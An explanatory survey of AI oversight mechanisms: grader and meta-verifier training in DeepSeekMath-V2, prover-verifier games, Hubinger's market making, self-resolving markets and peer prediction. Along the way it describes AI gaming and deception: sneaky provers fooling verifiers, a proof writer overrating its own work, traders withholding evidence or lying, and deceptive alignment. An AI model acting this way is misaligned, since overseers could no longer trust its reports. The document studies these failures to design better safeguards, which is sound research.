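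A critic can also invent faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, when they trained an AI to write and check proofs. Rewarding correct final answers wasn't enough, because bad reasoning can lead to a correct answer and many theorems have no numerical answer. So they trained a grader to list a proof's faults and score it: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had already scored a sample of proofs, and the grader's reward, apart from a formatting rule, was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

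Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A grader that also gives 0.5, but cites an algebra mistake that isn't there, gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore used mathematicians' ratings of the grader's reports to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which can reduce the reward for an invented mistake to zero. The average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, which the grader had just been trained to satisfy, so they may overstate the improvement.

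At first, the proof writer's reward was the score that the grader gave its proof. When Shao and colleagues had the writer assess its own proofs, it tended to rate them correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that 76% depends on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment, which must match the grader's score and give sound reasons. A worthless proof now gets a reward of 0.24 if the writer assesses it accurately and 0 if the writer rates it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

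On the hardest problems, the finished system wrote 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to rewrite the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

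Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like" because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But unlike in a debate, the grader gains nothing by defeating the writer, and both can do well, as in the proposer-critic experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

Several systems from 2026 use a similar division. The grader in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains with a meta-verifier and reads each proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if it passes every reading. It scored 82.1 on a version of F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and did much better than GPT-5.5. Repeated reading helps when a single reading is likely to miss an error. If each reading had a 30% chance of detecting a flaw, eight independent readings would detect it at least once 94% of the time. But if each reading also had a 5% chance of rejecting a valid proof,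 the system would reject about a third of valid proofs.

A separate AI checker can raise false alarms. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini that repeatedly writes, checks and corrects its own proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a separate AI checker failed in three runs to validate one of Aletheia's valid proofs. The researchers then gave the checker an assumption left unstated in the proof and a sketch of the solution. The checker still marked a step as flawed because it differed from a formula found online, but later withdrew the objection.

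### One network in several roles

The table compares what each role earns its reward for.

| Role | Earns reward for | What the reward relies on in training |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Winning the judge's verdict | The judge |
| Option generator | Predicting what people choose | People's past choices |
| Epistemic helper | Helping people reason | People's impressions or later test results |
| Helpful prover | Correct solutions that convince the verifier | Known answers and the verifier |
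| Sneaky prover | Incorrect solutions that convince the verifier | Known answers and the verifier |
| Verifier | Telling correct solutions from incorrect ones | Known answers |
| Translator | Convincing the verifier while keeping the solver's answer | The solver's answer, known answers and the verifier |
| Proof writer | High-scoring proofs and accurate self-assessment | The grader and the meta-verifier |
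| Proof grader | Accurate scores with genuine reasons | Mathematicians' scores and the meta-verifier |
| Meta-verifier | Accurate ratings of the grader's reports | Mathematicians' ratings |

In the trained systems, at least some of the reward depends on whether an answer or a proof is correct, so an AI gains less from persuasion alone. This requires known answers or expert scores. A debater's reward depends only on a verdict, so researchers can use debate where no such answers exist. To use the other systems there, they have to hope that what the AIs learned on checkable problems carries over.

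A single network sometimes fills more than one of these roles. On the hardest contest problems, one DeepSeek model both wrote and graded the proofs. Kirchner and colleagues also used one model, with different instructions, as both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared a network with the sneaky one. To test whether this sharing also explained why the verifier became harder to fool, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack it. These also took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds.

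One network can learn different behaviour for different roles, provided each role has its own reward. It also helps to keep the roles from seeing each other's working text. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving research-level results, found that a prover and verifier reasoned in circles when they shared the same working text, so the system makes them separate agents. In one test where both agents used GPT-5.5, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17. With so few acceptances, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as about 16%, and the result doesn't show how many of the rejected proofs were valid.

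Separate agents can still share blind spots. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that a model from a different family is often a better checker than the model that produced the solution. As models get stronger, they become worse at checking themselves and better at checking other families' work. Kirchner and colleagues also found that a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though unsuitable training settings could also explain the result. Shared blind spots also weaken the case for reading a proof eight times, because if one reading misses a flaw, the others probably will too.

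A missed error does more damage when later work builds on it. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, a system in which many AI workers prove results in parallel and use a shared collection of facts that a separate AI has reviewed. This review provides much less certainty than formal proof checking.

The same risk arises in training. In the last two rounds of training for DeepSeekMath-V2, the grader's scores, checked by the meta-verifier, completely replaced the mathematicians' scores. Shao and colleagues report that these scores agreed well with expert judgement. But if the same mistake occurred in all three roles, a flawed proof could earn full reward without any collusion.

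## What if one AI predicts the judge's final view and another tries to change it?

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed a protocol with two AIs. One, the *market maker*, predicts what the judge will think after reading all the arguments. The other, the *trader*, writes whatever argument will change that prediction most. Unlike in debate, neither AI has an answer to defend. They take turns until the prediction stops changing. After training, people discard the trader and ask the market maker their questions.

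Like the option generator in Nandi's design, the market maker earns reward for predicting people. But the option generator predicts what people would choose without help, while the market maker predicts what they would think after hearing the arguments. If the arguments would lead a person to the truth, the market maker can report the truth without anyone having to hear them.

### One question, step by step

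Suppose the question is whether the new payment code is safe to release. The market maker predicts that the judge's final probability will be 0.9. The trader may ask the market maker any question while choosing its argument. The trader then writes that when a customer's connection drops, the app resends the payment request and the code charges the card again. The market maker reads this and lowers its prediction to 0.4. The trader adds one minor argument about an unclear error message, and the loop ends. The judge reads both arguments and gives a final probability of 0.3.

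Training adjusts each AI to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it did. If pₜ is the market maker's prediction at step t and p* is the judge's final probability, the market maker's loss at that step is

−p* log(pₜ) − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ).

With natural logarithms, the prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 1.64 and the prediction of 0.4 has a loss of 0.63. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, for a prediction of exactly 0.3. The loss is calculated this way at every step, so training pushes even the first prediction, made before any argument, towards the judge's final view. That is why users can later rely on the market maker's first answer.

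The trader's loss is

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|,

so it does better the further it moves the prediction. Its first argument moved the prediction by 0.5, for a loss of −0.5. No prediction follows the last argument, so the judge's final view takes its place, and the loss is −0.1. The trader has no side. Raising the prediction from 0.4 to 0.9 would earn as much as lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4.

A bare yes or no may not be very useful, especially from a system that is sometimes wrong, so Hubinger extends the method to questions with written answers. The market maker assigns a probability to every text the judge might write, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual answer. The trader's reward becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra loss from keeping the old prediction if the new one is right. When the prediction moves from 0.9 to 0.4,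 the reward is 0.75.

Hubinger thinks this setup has an advantage over debate for such questions. Two debaters show the judge the best case for two answers, but a trader can bring up any answer that might convince the judge. The judge's final view should therefore be closer to what they would believe after considering everything. He added in the comments that he didn't hold this opinion very strongly.

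### What a stable prediction means

The protocol's name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if a statement turns out to be true. Suppose a "yes" share costs $0.90 and a "no" share $0.10, and someone with $10 can take an action that lowers the real probability of "yes" to 0.4. If they buy 100 "no" shares and then take the action, their expected payout is $60. If the action instead raised the probability to 0.95, spending the $10 on "yes" shares would give an expected payout of only about $10.56. In either direction, a bigger change in the probability brings a bigger expected profit.

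If many people could influence the outcome in this way and the price still doesn't move, it must already account for everything they could do. Otherwise, someone could profit by doing it. Hubinger replaces the statement with the judge's final opinion and the actions with arguments. A stable prediction then estimates what the judge would think after hearing every argument that could sway them, even if nobody has made those arguments yet. He calls this "a sort of reflective equilibrium".

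The analogy isn't exact because a real training run has a limited number of rounds. A stable prediction therefore shows at most that no single further argument would change much. This also assumes that the trader is good enough to find such an argument if there is one. If the trader overlooks the double charge, the prediction will settle at 0.9 and look just as stable.

### Buying the truth from a liar

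Hubinger found that his idea resembled an older one by Katja Grace. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace imagines a buyer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from an expert who has a lot of evidence but may show only the parts that support one side. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real but can't tell what the expert has left out, so they can't pay more for the truth.

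Grace's solution is to pay the expert each time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. If the buyer ends up with the wrong conclusion, the expert has passed up a payment, because showing the remaining evidence would have changed the buyer's mind once more. An expert who wants the most money therefore leaves the buyer with the right conclusion, though perhaps not with all the evidence.

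The buyer could cheat by privately accepting the evidence and refusing to admit it. Grace suggests tying the buyer's stated belief to an action. For example, if the question is whether to follow a plan, the buyer commits in advance to acting on whatever belief they state when the period ends. For questions that don't affect any decision, the buyer can commit to betting on their stated belief instead. Grace thinks the method works even for questions about what the buyer ought to do, since the expert needn't share or understand the buyer's values.

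The weakness of Grace's scheme is that the expert gains by making the buyer change their mind as often as possible. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, concluded that the scheme was untenable because the expert would split the evidence into ever smaller pieces.

Market making has a similar problem. When evidence points both ways, as it usually does, the trader can earn more by alternating between the two sides. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.5 and the trader has four facts, two for "yes" and two for "no", each strong enough to multiply or divide the odds by four. Suppose also that the market maker takes each fact at face value. If the trader presents both "yes" facts at once and then both "no" facts, the prediction rises to 0.94 and returns to 0.5, and the trader earns 0.88. If the trader alternates "yes" and "no" facts, the prediction rises to 0.8 and returns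 to 0.5 twice, and the trader earns 1.2. Splitting up evidence that all points the same way gains the trader nothing, since ten small steps from 0.9 to 0.4 earn the same total of 0.5 as one large step.

Storytellers have the same incentive. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) define surprise by the distance between an audience's current and previous beliefs, which is also how the trader's reward works. They analyse how to release information over time to maximise an audience's surprise or suspense, and apply the results to mystery novels, game shows and sports. Holding back information makes a novel better, but it wastes a judge's time, and the judge may never hear the fact that mattered if the loop ends early.

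### Keeping the trader short-sighted

Hubinger addresses this by requiring both AIs to be *myopic*, meaning that each maximizes only its reward for the current step. In the example with four facts, a myopic trader presents both "yes" facts at once, because that moves the prediction by 0.44 now, whereas saving one for later would move it by only 0.3 now.

Hubinger regards this requirement as an advantage, because he thinks nearly every proposal of this kind needs some form of myopia. A debater, for instance, must care only about winning the current debate. If it also cared about later debates, it might behave well throughout training so that people would deploy it, and then pursue other goals, which is called *deceptive alignment*. To rule this out in debate, an overseer would have to establish that the AI doesn't plan past the end of the debate. In market making, the overseer only has to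 establish that it doesn't plan beyond one step, which Hubinger expects to be considerably easier.

That may be optimistic, because a single step of market making can be a long argument, and writing a good one takes planning. An overseer who found signs of planning inside the trader would still have to work out whether the trader was planning its next sentence or the next round.

Hubinger would check for myopia by having a person estimate the probability that an AI's output is non-myopic, with help from the market maker. He would add this estimate to the AI's loss during training. The market maker would help to check both the trader and itself, but it would be least trustworthy when the check mattered most. Its help would also be useful only if its training had included many questions about oversight.

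Predicting honestly also requires a kind of myopia. If the judge could see the market maker's prediction and tended to defer to it, the market maker could make almost any prediction come true. Hubinger therefore wants the market maker to predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

Myopia doesn't stop the trader from lying, so Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate. Each argument comes with a snapshot of the trader from when it wrote the argument, and in the next round the trader can question the snapshot or inspect its internal workings. Suppose a lie about the payment code moves the prediction from 0.9 to 0.4. If the trader exposes the lie in the next round, the prediction returns to about 0.9 and the trader earns about 0.5. Once the market maker has learned that such lies are always exposed, it stops reacting to them, and the trader gains nothing by telling them.

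Until then, the trader earns 0.5 for the lie and another 0.5 for exposing it. A trader that planned ahead could profit by repeatedly lying and confessing, so the snapshots depend on the myopia requirement. They also work only for lies that questioning or inspection can reveal, and they don't keep the market maker honest, even though people will eventually use it.

### Can it settle as much as debate?

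The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in the comments on Hubinger's post that market making can settle fewer questions than debate for the same amount of reading, because the judge has to reach the right answer from the arguments rather than only recognise which of two arguments is better, as in debate.

Shah's example was a long sum, like the refund total. A debate about a million refunds needs only about twenty rounds, because an opponent will dispute any false subtotal. The judge has no such reason to believe a trader's subtotal, so must check all of the roughly one million additions. Shah therefore compared market making to NP and debate to PSPACE.

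Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's predictions. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument. For a single refund, the trader may cite the amount in the records. For a longer list, it may cite the market maker's prediction for each half and add the two.

If the market maker answers 23 and 21 for the two halves of the list of eight refunds but 45 for the whole list, the trader can cite the halves, the judge can confirm that they add up to 44, and the trader earns a reward. The trader has nothing to exploit only if the market maker answers 44, the correct total. Its answers for the halves must be right for the same reason, since each depends on two smaller sums, and so on down to single refunds that the judge can look up. This is a proof by induction, which starts from the smallest case and works up. Once training has made all these answers right, the market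 maker gives the correct total immediately, however long the list.

Hubinger later extended this argument to much harder problems. He showed that market making can reach EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which contains all of PSPACE. If the judge can also handle pointers to texts too long to read, market making reaches every problem that a computer can solve in finite time. Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP. These proofs assume that training finds the best possible market maker, that the judge reliably solves any problem a computer could solve quickly, and that the judge follows a strategy designed for the problem. Shah pointed out that none of these assumptions will hold in practice, but he thought the proofs were a worthwhile check, much as engineers might prefer a learning method that provably works under ideal conditions.

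Another commenter asked what happens when the market maker is only usually right. A sum of 1,024 refunds depends on 2,047 predictions, counting single refunds and every subtotal. If each prediction independently had a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of no errors would be about 13%. When predictions for refunds or subtotals are wrong, the right total may not have the lowest loss, and training may not reward it.

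Shah had a related worry about the start of training, when most of the market maker's answers are wrong. The trader can cite any of them, and the judge will then give feedback as if they were right. One reader thought accuracy would gradually spread from short sums to long ones, because a partly trained market maker is more likely to be right about short sums, and a judge who knows this will trust arguments that build on them. Hubinger suggested sometimes training on the smaller questions directly.

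Both suggestions require the judge to know which questions are smaller. In Shah's example of what can happen otherwise, the market maker believes that 2 + 5 = 8 and that 8 − 5 = 2. The trader can defend either false statement by citing the other, and the algebra connecting them is valid. The judge would notice the errors with numbers this small, but with long equations the judge might be able to check only the algebra.

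The same circular reasoning could occur in the code review. The market maker might rate the payment function safe because the checkout page validates the amount, and rate the checkout page safe because the payment function validates the amount. Each prediction is supported only by the other, and together they are self-fulfilling.

Hubinger answered that, in theory, the judge can always insist on arguments that lead to smaller claims. Shah doubted that people could do this in practice, since outside arithmetic it's often unclear which of two claims is smaller. For example, it's hard to say whether "the checkout page is safe" is a smaller claim than "the payment function is safe".

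Shah thought debate was less vulnerable to circular arguments, because the judge sees a whole line of argument and the opponent can point out the circle if it is short. Another commenter proposed that debaters lose points whenever they break a claim into parts. A debater with a circular argument would then keep losing points without ever reaching a claim the judge could check, and would lose the debate. Shah still expected that, in practice, some other argument might usually break the circle in market making too, and both he and Hubinger wanted to see experiments.

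### The hidden coin

Shah also questioned whether training would reach the truth even without circles. In Shah's example, the question is how many of a large number of coins came up heads. Both AIs can see all the coins, but the judge can inspect only one at a time. The judge counts the heads the trader has revealed and assumes half of the remaining coins are heads.

If the trader always reveals every coin, the judge reaches the true count, and a well-trained market maker predicts it from the start. The trader then earns nothing, because no argument moves the prediction. It can earn more by revealing some coins at random and sometimes revealing none, because the market maker can't predict which coins the judge will see.

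To illustrate the problem, suppose a coin has landed heads, the trader has one turn, and the judge, who hasn't seen the coin, will give heads a probability of 0.5 unless the trader reveals it. If the trader always reveals the coin, the market maker predicts 1 and the trader earns 0. If the trader reveals it half the time, the market maker's best first prediction is 0.75, midway between the judge's two possible final views. The trader then moves the prediction by 0.25 either way, up to 1 by revealing the coin or down to 0.5 by keeping quiet. Training therefore teaches the market maker to answer 0.75 even though it can see that the coin is heads.

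Hubinger replied that such a trader isn't myopic in his sense, because it chooses its behaviour partly to influence what the market maker learns to predict. A myopic trader would treat the market maker as fixed and make the best move now.

This stricter definition still doesn't solve the problem when there is only one coin and one turn. If the market maker predicts 1, a trader that treats this prediction as fixed should stay silent, because the judge will then say 0.5 and the trader will earn 0.5. If the market maker comes to expect silence and predicts 0.5, the trader does better by revealing the coin. Only the mixture of silence and revealing is stable. More turns might help if the loop continues until the judge has seen the coin. But a rule that stops the loop once predictions settle could end it too soon, since a market maker that predicts 1 has settled before the trader begins.

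Shah acknowledged that a judge could adopt a strategy that avoids the problem with the coins, but thought it unreasonable to expect people to discover such a strategy for every question. He contrasted market making with debate, in which two copies of an AI train against each other and the zero-sum rewards give them an equilibrium to converge to. In his view, market making isn't strictly a game, because the trader is trained to ignore later steps even though its arguments determine what it will face in them.

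### A settled judge can be wrong

Even if training works as intended, the market maker reports only the view that no further argument would change, and that view may be false. In Grace's scheme, such a view is closely connected to the truth because the buyer checks each piece of evidence and the expert can't invent any. Hubinger's trader writes text, and neither AI's reward depends directly on whether the text is true.

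Shah described a trader that tries to mislead the judge about the total of 100 numbers, which is really about 1,000. The trader reports two of the largest, 20 and 30, but claims it picked them at random, which would suggest a total of about 2,500. It earns something if this changes the judge's estimate even slightly.

Hubinger responded that the success would be temporary. If some later argument would persuade the judge to disregard the sample, the market maker will learn to expect that argument and ignore the trick. The truth therefore prevails if the best rebuttal of a false argument convinces the judge more than the false argument does. Hubinger accepts that this may fail, because some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one, even to a judge who has heard every reply. He considers this a danger in debate as well.

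A judge may also stop changing their mind because they have stopped listening. One commenter imagined an opening argument that persuades the judge to give an extreme answer and read nothing more. Another imagined an instruction to run out of the room, which would keep the prediction stable because the judge would never see the trader's next message.

Some questions take people longer to settle than any training run could last. One reader gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries and still disagree. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the market maker will predict whatever the judge thinks at that point, which may depend mostly on the judge's background and temperament.

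Hubinger preferred to continue each training question until the judge's view settles. But users could still ask questions that take much longer to settle than any in training, and he said nobody can be sure what the market maker would do with them. He guessed that the system would become deceptive if researchers simply scaled up existing methods. If it didn't become deceptive, he expected it to pursue some odd substitute for the intended goal. He considered this a problem with training in general and offered market making as a better goal to train towards, without claiming to know how to make an AI adopt it.

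The reader was concerned about decisions that can't wait, such as whether to join a proposed system of government run by AI. A market maker could give a confident answer within seconds. People would have no way to tell whether it was predicting the conclusion of a long, careful discussion or the judge's opinion after ten rounds.

### Tests without training

Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small working example for a course on AI alignment. It used open-weight language models in the roles and showed that existing models could follow the procedure. Holmes didn't implement the training or evaluate whether the method worked.

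In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on 16 models from three families. In each run, one model played both roles. As market maker, it stated a claim, gave its reasons and chose a number between 0 and 1 as its judgement. As trader, it wrote one sentence to raise or lower that number as much as possible, "without making up information". The run ended after ten judgements, or sooner if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the first and last judgements.

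The questions came from five datasets, all with yes-or-no style answers. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge, Scruples contains real people's moral dilemmas, and two parts of the ETHICS collection cover common-sense morality and justice. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
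|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| Llama | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. One mid-sized Qwen model gained 20 points on the justice questions, while the smallest Qwen model gained or lost less than 2 points on every set. The two open-weight GPT models each became less accurate on four of the five sets. Llama's average gain on TruthfulQA came almost entirely from its largest model, which gained 17 points, while the other three gained about 1 on average.

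Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they are capable enough to use the arguments but still uncertain enough to change their answers. This fits the Qwen results reasonably well but the others less well. In the GPT family, the smallest GPT-4.1 model gained most consistently, and Llama's two large gains were in its largest and second-smallest models. The researchers also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, though debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations.

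Unlike Hubinger's proposal, the experiment has no judge whose final view the market maker could predict. Instead, the market maker answers the question itself and then reconsiders after reading the trader's sentences. The result therefore measures whether a model's revised answers are better than its first ones. The trader's instructions are also written for a trader that argues in good faith, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't explore how well the method works when arguments are deceptive.

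Extra computation alone might explain much of the improvement. The baseline is a single judgement, while a full run includes three to ten judgements and the arguments between them. The researchers didn't test whether a model would do equally well if it answered the question ten times independently and took the majority answer, or if it were just asked to think again. Some models became less accurate, so additional rounds don't always help, but a plain request to reconsider could also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

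The stopping rule also adds some noise. It treats predictions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 as settled, even though they move from a weak "yes" to a weak "no" and one more round might reverse the answer again.

Most importantly, the experiment involved no training, so neither model was rewarded for its role. The trader moved the prediction because it was instructed to, and the market maker was not penalized for predicting badly. The gains therefore did not come from the pair of losses that defines market making. To test those losses, researchers would have to train both models against judges' final views on questions with known answers. They could begin with Shah's coin example, which he had considered testing with some simple code.

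## Can market participants be paid for honesty when nobody can settle the question?

Hubinger's market maker earns its reward by predicting a judge. An ordinary prediction market needs no judge, because traders' pay depends on something everyone later observes, such as an election result. Traders can therefore be paid so that stating their real belief is their best strategy.

The payment uses a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a score. A scoring rule is *proper* if no other forecast has a higher expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a lower one. The *logarithmic scoring rule* is strictly proper, and its score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose a trader believes there is a 70% chance that the new payment code will charge some customer twice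 in its first month. If the trader states 0.7, the expected score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61, compared with −0.76 for stating 0.9 and −0.69 for stating 0.5.

A market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. Under the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, a trader who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from p to q receives β ln(q/p), where β sets the size of the stakes. With β = 1, a trader who raises the probability of a double charge from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.34 if one occurs and loses 0.51 if none does. A trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to gain 0.08 from this trade, but would expect to lose 0.07 by exaggerating to 0.9. Each trader starts from the previous trader's forecast, so the intermediate forecasts cancel out in the organiser's total payment. If the market opens at 0.5, the organiser can lose at most β ln 2, however many people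 trade.

All this requires somebody to count the double charges at the end of the month. Overseers often can't check an outcome like that, because no later event will show whether the code is easy to maintain or whether a research plan was sound. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) explains that payment then has to depend on what the recipient thinks the information is worth.

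Paying for information by how much it seems to improve a forecast can reward a seller for withholding facts. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a numerical example, which also fits a review of payment code. A reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance of a bug. A seller of information knows that nobody tested the code with dropped connections, which would raise the reviewer's estimate to 40%. The seller also knows that a library blocks most repeated charges, which would bring the estimate back down to 20%. If the reviewer uses the logarithmic rule to judge how much the information improved the forecast, the first fact alone seems worth 0.31 and the two together only 0.04, so the seller does best by not mentioning the library. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would let the buyer look for further information about each offer before paying, but describe their version for training AI as still imperfect.

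### Letting the last trader settle the market

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the missing outcome with a later trader's forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their own. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. The final forecast determines what earlier traders earn. If it is 0.8, a trader who moved the market from 0.5 to 0.7 receives 80% of the payment for a "yes" (0.34) plus 20% of the payment for a "no" (−0.51), which comes to 0.17. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead, but nobody knows in advance who they will be.

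A trader paid for matching the final forecast wants to predict that forecast, which may differ from the trader's own belief. The final trader sees the earlier forecasts, so an earlier trader might exaggerate to make the final forecast more confident, because matching a confident forecast scores better than matching a hesitant one. Hiding the earlier forecasts instead gives traders a reason to shift their answers towards the view everyone started with.

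The solution is to have enough traders with new information between a trader's report and the final forecast. Suppose each trader has one independent yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time. By the paper's formula, 45 further clues guarantee that a trader's expected final forecast is within one percentage point of their honest belief, whatever they report. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula requires 149. Fewer might be enough, since the formula gives an upper bound on the trader's influence.

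Honesty is then an equilibrium, but not the only one. Another is for all traders to repeat the same forecast, though this is unattractive because nobody improves on anyone else's forecast and so they all earn nothing. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to swap "yes" and "no", though Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible.

The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have clues that are independent once the truth is fixed. The theory of ordinary markets makes much the same assumptions, but an ordinary market has some protection when they fail, because traders who all share a mistake still lose money once the outcome is known. In a self-resolving market, the final trader shares the mistake too, and the others profit from it.

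Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market, and they call such tests the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The traders had expected real results, so this isn't evidence that self-resolution works. According to the review, a conventional market settled at its own final price is a bubble with no fundamental value. Srinivasan and colleagues' design avoids this only if later traders bring new information and report it honestly. An overseer could fill the last places with trusted people, but if that takes 45 of them, the market may not save much human effort.

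### Paying for informative agreement

*Peer prediction* rewards participants when their answers help to predict other participants' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models with three roles. A *source* and a *target* answer the same question, and an *expert*, which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely the target is to give its answer, before and after reading the source's. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = 0.92. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often foresee both the right answer and the likely mistakes. The logarithmic rule works here because the outcome being predicted, the text of the target's answer, is observed.

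The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score, without using the correct answers. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion. The model presumably already knew many of the right answers, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the reward can restore honesty than that it can improve knowledge.

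In a test of deception detection, AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and relies heavily on what a participant tells it, so a misleading participant harms the expert's predictions more and earns less.

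But a stronger expert can make the scores useless. In another comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. An ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. The method worked much better in mathematics than in the humanities, where scores had almost no relation to accuracy. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

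The method also needs enough honest participants. In one experiment with four participants, the scores favoured deception once two of them were deceptive. A smaller expert resisted this better. The theory covers only participants who deceive on their own, not groups that collude.

Participants could also agree without being informative, for example by approving everything. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that gives no reward for this. Several models mark a batch of answers as correct or incorrect. For each pair of models, the researchers split the batch in two and count the answers in each half that both models marked correct (a), only the first did (b), only the second did (c) and neither did (d). The reward is ad − bc for one half multiplied by ad − bc for the other.

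Suppose each half contains two right answers and two wrong ones. Two accurate models give a = d = 2 and b = c = 0, so each half yields 4 and the payment is 16. If both models approve everything, a = 4 and the rest are 0, so they earn nothing despite agreeing every time. But if one model is accurate and the other reverses every judgement, each half yields −4 and the payment is again 16, because consistently reversed judgements are as informative as accurate ones. The researchers address this by starting near truthful behaviour and limiting how far each model can move from it.

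The majority verdict of three reviewing models, each with about 7 billion parameters, was right on 87.0% of a set of hard school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. The best single reviewer scored 82.9% on its own, about four points below the majority verdict. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the method scored 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing among four options.

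Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy if the models' judgements are independent given the true answer. They argue that this condition holds naturally because the models run separately. But separate models can still share blind spots, and the formula will then reward them for agreeing on a mistake.

### Settling the market with evidence

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) ask traders for evidence as well as forecasts. Their main example is a market for predicting which AI model is best at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly. The market closes once traders have submitted a set number of pieces, and the evidence then determines each model's chance of winning.

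The market pays for evidence by lowering its liquidity parameter, β, as the quality of the collected evidence rises. A trader who changes the winner's probability from p to q receives β₂ ln q − β₁ ln p, where β₁ and β₂ are the values of β before and after the trader's evidence. For example, if two models each have a probability of 0.5, and a trader lowers β from 10 to 9 by asking questions but leaves the forecast alone, the payment is 9 ln 0.5 − 10 ln 0.5 = 0.69, whichever model wins. If the forecast were already 0.9 and the trader agreed with it, the expected payment would be only 0.33. Traders therefore earn most for evidence when the market is most uncertain, and a cautious trader can earn money without changing the forecast.

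Traders who have bet on a model might hold back questions that it fails. To limit this, the market draws the winner at random, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly the evidence affects the winning probabilities. If a trader who holds a fraction w of all the evidence withholds some of it, those probabilities change by at most w/τ in total. With a high enough temperature, submitting everything and forecasting honestly is nearly the best strategy, whatever the other traders do.

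A higher τ limits a trader's influence more, but it also makes the better model win less often. Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions and model B answers 60%. At τ = 0.1, A wins 88% of the time, but a trader with a tenth of the evidence could in principle change the probabilities by a total of 1, so the limit offers little protection. At τ = 1, the limit falls to 0.1, or five percentage points for each model, but A wins only 55% of the time. Hossain and colleagues respond that the organiser can ignore the random draw and compare the models directly on the collected evidence.

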